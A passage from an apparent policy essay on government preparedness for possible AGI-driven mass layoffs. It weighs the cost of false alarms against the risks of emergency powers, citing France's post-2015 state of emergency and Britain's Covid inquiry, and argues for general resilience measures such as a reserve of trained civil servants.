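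The harm from a false alarm depends on what the trigger does. Suppose calling up the reserve of civil servants costs $50 million and would prevent $1 billion of harm if the layoffs were real. The government should call it up if the chance that the layoffs are real is more than 5%. If the reserve would prevent only $500 million of harm, the threshold is 10%. A trigger that shut down an industry would need much stronger evidence, and officials should confirm the emergency before using it.

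Emergency powers are more dangerous than false alarms because governments may keep them or use them for other purposes. France declared a state of emergency after the terrorist attacks of November 2015, and within weeks the government used it to put 24 climate activists under house arrest. Parliament extended the emergency six times. It ended after two years, but a new law had made versions of several of its powers permanent.

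This is a good reason not to give governments broad new powers over people in advance, but it applies much less to the reserve and the automatic benefits, which require only money and staff. The same is true of most measures that would help the invented benefit office. Powers to shut down AI systems or inspect companies are harder to limit, so they need expiry dates, court review and public records of their use.

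Simons and colleagues argue that building resilience doesn't require foreseeing every possible failure, because resilience helps people absorb and recover from surprises. But they also say that resilience is always resilience to something, and they had to choose particular threats before they could measure it. Aldane (2026), in *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*, describes how departments can use scenarios from Britain's Government Office for Science to test their plans against several possible futures instead of relying on one forecast.

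Detailed plans can fail badly. The public inquiry into Britain's response to Covid-19 concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic, because its plans concentrated on influenza. Some more general preparations worked well in the same crisis, including the national payment system at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions and the bank details that the American tax authority already held, although neither was intended for a pandemic. A reserve of trained civil servants would also be useful after a flood or a cyberattack, even if AGI never caused mass layoffs.
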